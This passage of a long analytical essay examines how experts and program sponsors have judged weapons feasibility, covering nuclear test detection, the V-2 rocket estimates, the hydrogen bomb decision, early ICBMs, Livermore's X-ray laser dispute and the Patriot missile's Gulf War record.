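The United States stopped testing in September 1992, and the evidence since then has favored Kidder's side. The laboratories now take warheads apart every year, test components, run computer simulations and carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Their directors have reported annually since 1996 on whether they need a nuclear test, and have not asked for one. A major worry was that plutonium would deteriorate with age, but the JASON group reviewed the laboratories' work in 2006 and found that the plutonium in most warheads should last at least 100 years. The 2002 National Academies committee, which included Agnew, judged that the country could maintain its existing warheads without testing. The 2012 committee found that the technical means of doing so were better than expected.

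The laboratories also have an incentive to say that the program that replaced testing works, since it brings them billions of dollars a year and a director who said it had failed would be criticizing his own institution. Nobody has exploded one of these aging warheads to check. Still, the prediction was that confidence would erode, and the people who would know best have reported every year that it hasn't. After Trump called in October 2025 for a return to testing, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

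### Comparing the records

Missile-defense critics have a better record on countermeasures than test-ban opponents. The decoys they described rely on simple physics. By 1999, American intelligence already expected emerging missile powers to have them, and in 27 years of testing the Pentagon has not shown that it can defeat good ones. Test-ban opponents were right that nuclear tests can be muffled, but muffling is weaker and harder to use than they first said. The violations they cited have either been discredited or remain in doubt, and they have so far been wrong about the warheads.

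I don't think this means that doves judge technology better than hawks do, because repetition makes a cheat easier to catch and an attack harder to stop. If a network has only a 30 percent chance of catching each muffled test, a country that needs five tests has an 83 percent chance of being caught at least once, which may be enough to deter it. If a shield has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, which is better than any system has done against ballistic missiles in war, its chance of stopping all of ten warheads is 35 percent.

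Seismologists also get more practice than the people who test missile interceptors. They record thousands of earthquakes and mining blasts a year, none arranged to be easy to identify, and can use them to measure how often they confuse the two. Their estimates have been open to correction in both directions for almost 70 years, as the change from 5 kilotons to 20 in 1959 shows. The ground-based interceptor has been tested less than once a year, at $200 million to $300 million per test, and the people who arrange the tests know where the target is coming from and what it will look like. A claim that an opponent will defeat a system deserves more trust if the system's builders have avoided testing it against the countermeasure than if they have measured the countermeasure's effect and published the result.

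## Judging the wrong design: the V-2, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile

An expert judging a weapon that nobody has built has to imagine a particular version of it. If that version is poor, the expert can correctly show that it will not work and still be wrong about the weapon, as Rutherford was right about one way of releasing atomic energy and wrong about the others. Experts made this mistake about the first ballistic missile and the first intercontinental one, and nearly made it about the hydrogen bomb. Rivalry, policy and professional habit helped to keep their attention on the poor versions.

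### Lord Cherwell and the 60-ton rocket

On October 3, 1942, German engineers first successfully flew the rocket later known as the V-2. It was 46 feet long and weighed nearly 13 tons, of which about nine were alcohol and liquid oxygen. It could carry a warhead of just under a ton about 200 miles. British intelligence began receiving reports of rocket trials that winter but had none of these figures. In April 1943 Winston Churchill put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister and his son-in-law, in charge of the investigation.

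According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's wartime defences, the British experts had no firm information about the V-2's fuel and tended to assume it was cordite, a solid propellant they knew well. A solid-fuel rocket burns its charge inside its casing, which has to be thick enough to hold the pressure. The V-2 pumped liquid propellants from thin tanks into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber had to be that strong.

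The first British estimate, in April, put the rocket at 9.5 tons with a 1.25-ton warhead, which was close by luck. Reports from informants, and photographs of large rockets at Peenemünde, the German test station on the Baltic, then drove the estimate up. By late June Sandys was reporting a weight of 60 to 100 tons and a warhead with two to eight tons of explosive.

Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, disputed this picture before the Defence Committee on June 29. He doubted that the Germans would put effort into a weapon so unwieldy and so hard to reconcile with what engineers thought possible. He pointed out that the Germans had left the rockets in plain view, and he suspected a hoax to conceal something real, possibly a flying bomb. In October he still expected to learn after the war that "the rocket was a mare's nest". Collier notes that his objections still assumed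 a rocket of about 60 tons.

Later writers have attributed a stronger claim to Cherwell. Phillips (2024) writes in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government* that Cherwell insisted the rocket was scientifically impossible, but adds that the argument was mainly about the weight of the warhead. The official history shows only that he thought a rocket of the size Sandys described was implausible. He was right that Germany had no such rocket, and that it was developing a flying bomb, the V-1.

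The military history website Weapons and Warfare attributes Cherwell's objections to his rivalry with Sandys, saying that he searched his scientific knowledge for them because Sandys had taken up the rocket first. Cherwell's motive is hard to establish, since anyone could reasonably have doubted a 60-ton rocket. But the form of the dispute discouraged both men from questioning the weight. Sandys thought preparing defenses was more urgent than finding out exactly what the rocket was like, and Cherwell only had to show that the rocket Sandys described made no sense.

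Sandys therefore made the same mistake as Cherwell but drew the opposite conclusion. Officials calculated that a month of hourly rocket strikes on London, each with a ten-ton warhead, might kill 108,000 people. The V-2 killed about 2,700 people in Britain in nearly seven months.

The experts changed their minds about liquid fuel after Isaac Lubbock, an oil-company engineer, visited the United States in the summer of 1943. He learned that a pump could force liquid fuel into a rocket's combustion chamber without the heavy bottles of compressed air that British engineers had expected to need. Ten of the eleven members of a technical committee then agreed that a single-stage rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. Alwyn Crow, who ran Britain's own rocket development, dissented. He had an institutional incentive to defend his department's methods, although he accepted that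 a multi-stage rocket built with them might reach 130 miles.

Even then the experts went on assuming that the rocket weighed 60 to 70 tons. They insisted that a rocket that heavy would need a giant mortar or an extra stage to get it started, so photographic interpreters spent months looking for mortars. Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, had likewise expected launch sites served by rail. The Germans launched V-2s from small platforms set into the surface of a road.

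### What R. V. Jones had that the rocket experts lacked

R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, relied on agents, prisoners and photographs. His report of June 26, Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), concluded that the rocket was real "beyond doubt of 'planting'". If it were a hoax, as Cherwell theorized, the Germans would have been inviting bombers to Peenemünde, which made sense only if the place did not matter to them. Jones found evidence that Peenemünde did matter in a German Air Ministry clerk's circular about petrol coupons. It listed the experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, with Peenemünde above some that Jones already knew to be important. The Defence Committee accepted the case, and the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde that August.

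Jones had already seen an expert make this kind of error. In 1940 he concluded that German bombers were finding British cities by flying along radio beams. A leading authority on radio waves objected that short-wave beams could not bend far enough around the earth to reach a bomber over England, and his opinion nearly stopped the flight planned to look for them. Churchill ordered the search to go ahead, and on June 21 an aircraft found the beams. In a 1947 lecture that the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* reprints, Jones argued that a country's own expert is just another source, who "spies on the laws of nature" and may be mistaken like any other spy.

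That lecture makes Jones's record look a little better than it was. In it he set his own estimate of a 12-ton rocket with a one-ton warhead against the rocket experts' estimate of an 80-ton rocket with a ten-ton warhead. But *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of Collier's history, dates his figures to August 10, 1944, only four weeks before the first V-2 fell on London. In mid-July he had still inferred a warhead of three to seven tons from craters in Germany and Poland. Documents captured in Normandy, fragments smuggled out by the Polish resistance, and the wreck of a V-2 that had come down in Sweden settled the question. Together, this physical evidence showed that the rocket burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, and its weight could be worked out from that.

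### The odds on the Super

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the advisory group, the General Advisory Committee (1949). A hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusing light nuclei, whereas an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. The committee described a design in which an atomic bomb would ignite a small amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the tritium would ignite a much larger mass of deuterium, a cheaper form.

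The committee wrote its technical account separately from its recommendations. It declined to give odds for any particular design and warned that only a full test could show whether one worked. But it judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years".

All eight members present opposed the all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to propose a pledge that other nations could join. The six also included doubts about feasibility in their policy argument, writing that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". This does not contradict the odds in the report, but a president who read only the recommendation would have thought the bomb less feasible than the report did.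 The six were equally doubtful that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage bomb six years later, in November 1955.

We can check the forecast for bias by comparing it with what the bomb's supporters believed. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and a leading advocate of the bomb, urged Truman to go ahead in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) and put the chance of success at "better than 50-50". A commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* also gives better than even odds, with a minimum time of three years. These estimates were probably not independent, since the commissioners had the committee's report in front of them. But Strauss did not give a higher figure, though he had good reason to if he thought the committee had deliberately understated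 the odds.

President Truman decided in January 1950 to proceed with the hydrogen bomb. Calculations by the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett then showed that the design would need far more tritium than Edward Teller, its main champion, had estimated. In August, Los Alamos' own review, *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), concluded that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. The main physical question was whether a cylinder of deuterium lit at one end would keep burning along its length, and further calculations suggested that it would not. Hans Bethe wrote in 1954 that people at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the country into the program on calculations he must have known were incomplete. Bethe had opposed the program, but the calculations do show that Teller was too optimistic about his own design.

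In early 1951 Teller and Ulam found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb first compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The first full test, on November 1, 1952, released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT, more than 800 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Because its fuel was a liquid that had to stay extremely cold, the device weighed 82 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to deliver. On March 1, 1954, eight months before the end of the committee's five-year estimate, the laboratory tested a far lighter device with solid fuel.

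The committee had given odds of building a hydrogen bomb by any design, so its forecast came true even though the bomb that worked used a design it had not described. It went wrong when it reasoned from the design it had in mind and saw no chance that smaller hydrogen bombs could be an economical alternative to atomic ones. Within a few years the United States was building warheads that weighed less than a ton and exploded with the force of a megaton, or a million tons of TNT.

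### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past associations with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, partly "by claiming that it was not feasible". At the hearing the following spring, Oppenheimer said the committee's sentence about a better than even chance expressed only uncertainty, which he had thought sound, and did not call the bomb infeasible. He said some people at the time would have called the sentence too cautious, and others would have said that nobody could build the bomb at all.

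Oppenheimer told the board that the 1949 design had been a "tortured thing" and that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it. The engineering had evidently affected his advice about whether to build the bomb, even though the committee had presented its objection as a moral one. His testimony makes his moral position look less firm, but it does not show that he had misstated the odds of success.

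The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and the majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "disturbing". The commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Strauss, by then its chairman, wrote the majority opinion. He based it on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied giving weight to his views on the bomb. In 1949 Strauss had sent Truman the same odds of building the bomb that Oppenheimer had signed. The government had thus accused Oppenheimer of falsely claiming that the bomb was infeasible, which he had not done. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision.

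Whether the country should have built the bomb is a separate question. Herbert York reviewed the dispute in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged the committee's advice basically correct. He had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded in 1952 largely to speed up work on hydrogen bombs. His verdict carries some weight because the laboratory had gained from the opposite decision, although he had come to support arms control by the time he wrote.

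### Vannevar Bush and the 3,000-mile rocket

In August 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told military planners he doubted that anyone could ever build a rocket like the V-2 with a range of more than 1,000 miles. On December 3 he told a Senate committee that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". In a 1949 book he argued that the V-2's range of 200 miles was nearly the limit for a single-stage rocket. *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) quotes all three.

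The V-2 reached about 0.9 miles per second. Project RAND, the Air Force's new research group, calculated in May 1946 that a missile with a range of 6,000 miles would need to reach about 4.4. Each equal gain in speed multiplies the weight of fuel a rocket needs. The V-2 weighed about three times as much full as empty. Allowing for gravity and air resistance, a single-stage rocket with the same engines would have to weigh roughly 50 times as much full as empty to reach 4.4 miles per second.

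Bush was therefore right that nobody could extend the V-2's range across an ocean. But engineers had other options, including better fuels, lighter tanks and multi-stage rockets, which drop parts on the way up. Bush knew about multi-stage rockets but thought the cost "astronomical", and Gainor notes that he neglected fuels. Thor, a single-stage American missile, flew more than 1,000 miles in 1957, which refuted the doubt he had expressed in August 1945. His Senate testimony held up better. The first Soviet intercontinental missile flew in 1957 and the American Atlas reached its full range in 1958, and 12 years may well count as the "many" in his testimony.

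Optimists were also wrong, as when RAND judged in the same 1946 study that the United States could launch a satellite within five years for about $150 million. The country launched its first in 1958. Bush had no weapon to sell, but he did have views on policy. According to his biographer, he worried that Americans saw "push-button war" as an easy way to avoid the difficulty of real war, and he preferred short-range missiles that could shoot down bombers.

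### Did the Air Force prefer bombers?

In 1946 the Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, hired the aircraft company Convair to develop a ballistic missile. When money ran short, they cut that project and kept funding winged missiles, which flew like pilotless aircraft. Edmund Beard, whose 1976 book influenced most later accounts, argued that officers who had made their careers in bombers resisted a weapon that would replace them. Gainor instead attributes the delay mainly to the limited power of early atomic bombs and the engineering problems of long-range missiles.

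Accuracy was one of the worst problems. Atlas was originally required to land its warhead within 1,500 feet of a target 5,000 miles away, or one part in about 17,600. One expert estimated in 1945 that the V-2 could land within ten miles at a range of 200, or one part in 20. A long-range missile also had to carry a heavy atomic warhead. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile program from 1954, estimated that in 1951 the missile would have needed seven engines and weighed a million pounds, compared with three engines and about a quarter of a million pounds for the Atlas that flew. Schriever was a sponsor of the missile, and his service had a record to defend after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but he had given Congress the same basic explanation in 1956.

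Gainor's explanation works well up to about 1952 but less well afterwards. In December 1952, a few weeks after the first hydrogen bomb test, an Air Force advisory committee suggested relaxing the accuracy requirement, but the Air Force did not give Atlas a high priority until March 1954. Beard claimed that officers who lost the argument about warheads found other arguments, and the 15-month delay is consistent with that. Rivalry between the services eventually helped the missile, since some commanders agreed to the program partly because they feared losing it to the Army.

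### How a bigger bomb made a worse aim good enough

In March 1953 Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told an Air Force advisory board that by 1960 a hydrogen bomb weighing less than a ton could yield a megaton. That was 50 times the power of the atomic warhead originally planned for the Atlas missile.

The distance at which a bomb can destroy a target grows much more slowly than its power. An explosion's energy spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the distance, so the distance at which the blast has a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. The cube root of 50 is about 3.7. A missile with the new warhead could therefore miss by about 3.7 times as much and do the same damage to its target. (The area destroyed grows with the square of the distance. The 1949 committee used the same rule when it equated 100 to 1,000 times the energy with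 20 to 100 times the area.)

The table applies the cube-root rule to the original requirement.

| Power compared with the first planned warhead | Miss that does the same damage |
|---|---|
| The same | 1,500 feet |
| 8 times | 3,000 feet |
| 50 times (the one-megaton warhead) | About 5,500 feet, or 0.9 nautical miles |
| About 530 times | 2 nautical miles |
| About 1,800 times | 3 nautical miles |

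In October 1953 Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's research chief, had von Neumann assemble a committee on long-range missiles. It reported on February 10, 1954, that the warhead would need to weigh only 1,500 pounds and that a miss of two or even three nautical miles would be acceptable. The table shows that the new warhead's power alone would have justified allowing a miss of only about one nautical mile. The committee allowed more because it also lowered the standard of success, accepting less damage at the point of aim. A megaton bomb exploded in the air wrecks ordinary houses about four miles away, so a missile that missed by three would still destroy much of a city, though it might spare a concrete bunker.

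Another obstacle had disappeared in the same way. A warhead falling back into the atmosphere at such speed becomes so hot that the streamlined cones engineers had tested melted. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, an aeronautical engineer at a government laboratory in California, worked out that the nose should be blunt, because a blunt nose pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it and much of the heat goes into the air instead of the warhead.

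Gardner wanted a favorable verdict, and von Neumann, who feared the Soviet Union intensely, wanted the missile. The committee had thin evidence that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and its members toned down that claim after the first draft. Its technical case was much stronger. Bruno Augenstein of RAND had separately reached similar conclusions, and weeks later the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 showed that a light warhead was practical. The committee expected an operational missile to take six to eight years, and the Air Force deployed Atlas in 1959, after about five and a half.

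### Asking which designs an argument covers

Anyone told that a technology is impossible can ask whether the argument would still hold for a different design. It helps to find the figure the argument depends on and ask where it came from. The 60-ton weight came from an assumption about fuel, and bombarding London did not require it. The 1,500-foot limit came from a particular warhead and a particular idea of the target.

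Some arguments rule out more than one design. David Parnas objected that nobody could trust the software for Reagan's missile shield, because its first realistic use would be in a nuclear war. His objection held for any sensors or weapons the builders might choose, as long as the shield had to work the first time. The decoy argument applies to any interceptor that has to pick out a warhead in space from its path alone, but not to one that strikes while the missile's engines are still burning. Arguments that nobody could ever align an AI system should also be checked for which designs they cover.

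Sponsors can abuse the test, because a better design might turn up for any weapon that has failed. That possibility alone is little evidence that one will, and the hydrogen bomb design of 1949 never did work. Von Neumann's case in 1953 was persuasive because he gave a weight, a yield and a date, and other physicists could check his reasoning before the nuclear test. General Guetlein has given no comparable figures for the new technologies he expects to make Golden Dome cheaper, so outsiders have little reason yet to raise their estimate of its chances.

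## Who runs the tests: program incentives and disputed results

General Guetlein can count on unspecified new technologies because his office controls most of the information about Golden Dome. Sponsors usually have this kind of control. They build the weapon, run its tests and decide which results to publish, and they mostly claim that it works.

### Why program managers sound optimistic

According to Lin, a program manager's first concern is to keep the program alive. A program that loses its funding early cannot prove itself, so a manager competing with others for the same budget has little reason to be candid about problems. In peacetime, a budget cut is a more immediate risk than defeat in war. Lin repeats a service joke that the Navy's adversary may be Russia or China but its true enemy is the Air Force. Military culture also prizes a "can-do" attitude, which can make an engineer who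 reports bad news look defeatist.

Lin's best evidence about culture comes from Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan in the early 2000s to link light vehicles, drones, sensors and guided munitions in one network. The Army spent at least $19 billion on it before cancelling it. RAND researchers who studied the failure found that managers thought they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

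The Airborne Laser cost about $5 billion over more than 15 years. Sheila Widnall, then secretary of the Air Force, said it might rank with the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the microchip. The laser shot down its test missile in February 2010, but the Pentagon ended the program in December 2011. Defense Secretary Gates had told Congress that the laser would need to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to fire from a safe distance. The test showed that a flying laser could destroy a missile, but not that it could do so from a safe distance in a war.

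The Navy's rail gun had a similar gap between test performance and usefulness at sea. Tom Boucher, a program officer at the Office of Naval Research, called it a "revolutionary leap" in 2017, four years before the Navy gave it up. The gun had fired projectiles at hypersonic speed (more than five times the speed of sound), but a gun can do that and still wear out its barrel too quickly to be useful on a ship. In 2024, soldiers in the Middle East tried the Army's 50-kilowatt lasers, mounted on armored vehicles. According to Laser Wars' *The Army Is Already Ditching Its Most Powerful Laser Weapon Yet*, the results were "very different" from those in the laboratory and on test ranges, and the Army moved on to another design.

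Lin picked technologies that people had called revolutionary, not a representative sample of weapons programs, so his cases can't show how often sponsors are wrong. Some of his quotations are advertising, which few officials would mistake for a forecast. He is also a little too skeptical of lasers. He writes that no nation has documented a battlefield kill with one, but Israel announced in May 2025 that its lasers had shot down Hezbollah drones the year before. The defense ministry and the manufacturer made that announcement, so it is a sponsor's claim too.

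### What secrecy changes

Secrecy makes it hard for the best-qualified experts to correct a program's sponsors. Outside experts cannot see the data, and inside experts risk their jobs or security clearances if they discuss it. Favorable results also leak more easily than unfavorable ones. In February 1981, the magazine *Aviation Week* published leaked results from a secret X-ray laser test, including a reported peak power of several hundred terawatts. According to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*, nobody has officially confirmed the figures. A scientist who thought them exaggerated could not have explained why without revealing classified information.

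The X-ray laser was a cluster of thin rods around a nuclear bomb. When the bomb exploded, its radiation would make each rod emit an intense beam of X-rays just before the blast destroyed it, so one bomb in space might disable dozens of missiles. The Livermore laboratory first produced such a beam underground in November 1980. The X-ray laser became the laboratory's largest research effort after Reagan's 1983 speech, according to *X-ray lasers*, a 2021 account by the Livermore scientist Nilsen.

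### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

A test on December 16, 1983, strengthened the evidence that the X-ray laser worked. Six days later Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore, wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He reported that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the program, drafted a correction to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", which implies a weaker understanding of the physics, and to explain that the laser needed more experiments before anyone could judge whether it would make a weapon.

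The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He thought Keyworth, a physicist himself, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would allow for it. Teller later explained that the basic scientific question was whether anyone could demonstrate an X-ray laser. Livermore had done so, and Teller called the rest "engineering". Teller and Woodruff were using different standards of success.

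In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as a calculation. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. In another draft letter, Woodruff judged such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He estimated that even the original, dimmer design could not reach its brightness goal before the end of the century at current funding. With about $150 million a year, the original design might get there sooner, but a complete weapon would then take several billion dollars more.

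Batzel stopped this letter too, objecting that it requested money from Nitze outside the normal budget process. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for about two hours and left nothing in writing. He never reached McFarlane. The White House therefore had Teller's claims in writing but no written corrections.

Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. The dispute became public two years later, when scientists who opposed SDI released the complaint he had made to the University of California, which ran the laboratory. In the Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), Woodruff told reporters that they would never know which statements he meant, because the information was "legitimately classified".

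### What the auditors compared

A congressman then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reported that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's, resembled most of the statements he had objected to. For example, three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff himself wrote that two of the three measured quantities were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory had also given dates for the original design that roughly matched Teller's, though those dates assumed funding that never came. Livermore scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

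These findings weaken Woodruff's charge but do not clear Teller. GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones without checking whether the official ones were right. It could therefore show that Teller had mostly agreed with his laboratory, which had a large program to protect, but not that either was correct. GAO also did not search the official records for anything like the claim about the desk-sized device. In February 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the claim, and he later added that none refuted it.

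The Energy Department had already run its own inquiry, led by a former president of the Sandia weapons laboratory and a former director of Livermore. It found that Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves. The officials who had received the claims said they did not feel misled, though they had relied on the claims and might be expected to say so. In July 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington said, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, he wanted such arguments "fought out inside the lab", although Woodruff's letters there had already failed. A congressman demanded that GAO retract its report. GAO refused, but conceded that some of the scientists it had interviewed might since have changed their minds, according to The Scientist's *National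 Lab Briefs* (1989).

In April 1985 Wood briefed the director of the CIA using results that Livermore later found to be wrong. GAO (1986) reported that the laboratory's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some measurements, but found no design flaw in the instruments. In December 1985 another nuclear test showed that the beam was dimmer than the scientists had thought, and attempts to focus it failed.

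An X-ray laser can work and still be far too weak to use as a weapon. Soviet scientists, who had started their own program after reading the Aviation Week article, later reported a test with an output of 100 kilojoules. If that beam widened by one meter for every 50 km it traveled, at 4,000 km it would be 80 meters across and cover about 5,000 square meters. It would deliver about 20 joules per square meter, less than sunlight in space delivers in a fiftieth of a second.

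The program ended when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the technical record is still secret. Livermore built an X-ray laser, so Teller was right about the physics, but it never led to a weapon. Hecht suspects that Teller and Wood misjudged the engineering, wanted the credit, were too attached to the idea, and hoped to frighten the Soviet Union. He doubts that anyone will learn how much each of these mattered.

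### The interceptor test of 1984

In August 1993 the New York Times reported a more serious accusation against the same program. Unnamed former Reagan administration officials told the paper that the Army had rigged the June 1984 test in which an interceptor first struck a dummy warhead in space. They said the target carried a radio beacon and the interceptor a receiver, so the interceptor only had to follow the signal. The aim was supposedly to frighten the Soviet Union into spending money, but the result also impressed Congress. Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary at the time of the test, denied deceiving Congress but said misleading an opponent was normal.

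GAO reported in 1994 that a deception plan had existed. In the early tests of the series, officials planned to set off an explosive charge on the target if the interceptor passed close without hitting it, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and officials dropped the plan before the fourth test, which succeeded. GAO concluded from the records that the fourth interceptor had found its target with its own infrared sensor and that the hit was real.

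But the Army had made the target easier to see. It heated the dummy warhead before launch and had it fly side-on, which together raised its infrared signature by 110 percent. Because the signal falls with the square of the distance, the target was visible from about 1.45 times as far away. GAO thought these changes were reasonable for a first demonstration, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about them. Although the accusers were wrong about the beacon, they were right that the public account left out something important.

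### Patriot's falling score

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Television showed bright flashes over cities as the Army tried to shoot down many of the missiles with Patriot, a system designed against aircraft and later adapted for missile defense. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once claimed 33 successes in 33 attempts, and President Bush said Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later told Congress that by "intercepted" Bush meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

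By December 1991 the Army was claiming success against more than 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel. In April 1992, as a House committee prepared to question it, the Army lowered these figures to 70 and 40 percent. At the hearing, GAO testified that the records did not support the project manager's claim of 70 percent.

The Army scored an engagement as a "warhead kill" if the Patriot made the warhead explode, burn or fail to detonate, and as a "mission kill" if it pushed the Scud off course and the defended area suffered no significant damage. Anything else was a "no kill", and there was no category for "unknown". In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Hildreth (1992) reviewed the classified evidence for each claim and found that in most cases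 the Army had relied on the absence of reported damage on the ground to show that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

This inference works if a warhead was heading for a crowded city and somebody looked for the crater. In about a fifth of the claimed kills, however, the warhead might have come down on open or thinly populated ground. Army investigators visited some sites days or weeks later and did not search everywhere a warhead might have fallen. Some Iraqi warheads reportedly contained only concrete, so they would have done little damage whether or not a Patriot hit them. In one case, the Army recorded no damage although American and Saudi officials had reported finding missile debris in a crater.

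The Patriot's computer also recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near its target. But the Army acknowledged that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy the warhead. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and they tended to break up as they fell, so the computer could also have been tracking a piece of the missile's body instead of the warhead. Data recorders would have provided better evidence, but American commanders had decided not to attach them because they feared they might shut the system down.

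Hildreth found convincing evidence for about one warhead kill. He did not say that Patriot had destroyed only one, and he allowed that more data might support the Army. In September 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* found strong evidence of warhead kills, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. It found weaker evidence in another 16 percent.

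### What the television cameras could show

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former Pentagon adviser, thought the true number was close to zero. He collected more than 140 videotapes, mostly from news crews, and found 31 attempted interceptions, of which he counted 24 as clear misses. In the other seven, the fireball covered the target, but he judged only two or three to be hits and saw no sign that any of the seven had destroyed a warhead. In two cases he saw an explosion on the ground afterward.

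After Postol published an article on Patriot in *International Security*, Pentagon investigators told him that it contained secret information. He said he had used only public sources. *Placebo Defense*, Gordon Mitchell's study of the controversy, treats this dispute as part of the struggle over what the public could learn. Robert Stein, a manager at Raytheon, which made Patriot, wrote a rebuttal for the same journal.

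In October, GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected the videotapes as a way to count hits and misses. A television camera took 30 frames a second, while the cameras on test ranges took 120 to 250. While a television camera recorded one field (half a frame), the missile and the interceptor could move up to 70 meters relative to each other, but a Patriot had to explode within a few meters of a warhead to be likely to destroy it. A single camera also cannot show depth, and some of the tapes may have been spliced together from different engagements. GAO did not analyze the tapes itself, and its experts included people from the Army, industry and universities.

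These are good reasons to doubt a hit on film but much weaker reasons to doubt a miss. With a single camera, a flash far behind a Scud can appear to be on top of it, but two objects that look far apart must be at least that far apart. A timing error of 70 meters also can't make a hit look like a miss of several hundred meters, and Postol estimated that some Patriots had missed by more than 1,800 meters. If the fireball looked more than 100 meters wide on television when a test photograph showed about ten, the glare probably made some misses look like hits.

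Another possible objection is that the Army often fired two or more Patriots at a Scud, so a Scud could be destroyed even if one interceptor missed. If pairs of Patriots had destroyed half the Scuds, roughly what the Army claimed, each shot would have had about a 29 percent chance of success, assuming the two shots were independent. Around nine of the 31 filmed attempts should then have been hits, but Postol found three at most. The gap is too large to attribute to luck unless the filmed attempts were an unusually bad sample.

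The American Physical Society set up a panel in 1993 to examine the dispute. One of its members, O'Dean Judd, had been chief scientist of the SDI Organization, so he had no obvious reason to favor Postol. In its review, *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), the panel found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the video evidence, and rejected the main objections to using the tapes. Stein replied with a Raytheon colleague and the physicist Peter Zimmerman in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), which the journal printed without its full peer review. In January 2001 William Cohen, the departing defense secretary, said that the Patriot had not worked in the Gulf War.

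| Date | Source | Patriot's record against Scuds |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 |
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 "intercepted" |
| December 1991 | Army | More than 80% in Saudi Arabia, more than 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army, revised | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Hildreth | Evidence good enough for about one warhead kill |
| April 1992 | Postol | Two or three hits in 31 filmed attempts, no warhead destroyed |
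| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence in about 9% of engagements, weaker evidence in 16% |

Postol was right that the official figures were far too high, and probably right that the Patriot interceptors of 1991 destroyed few warheads or none. Ukraine has since used newer Patriots to shoot down Russian hypersonic missiles.

### Iron Dome and the same critic

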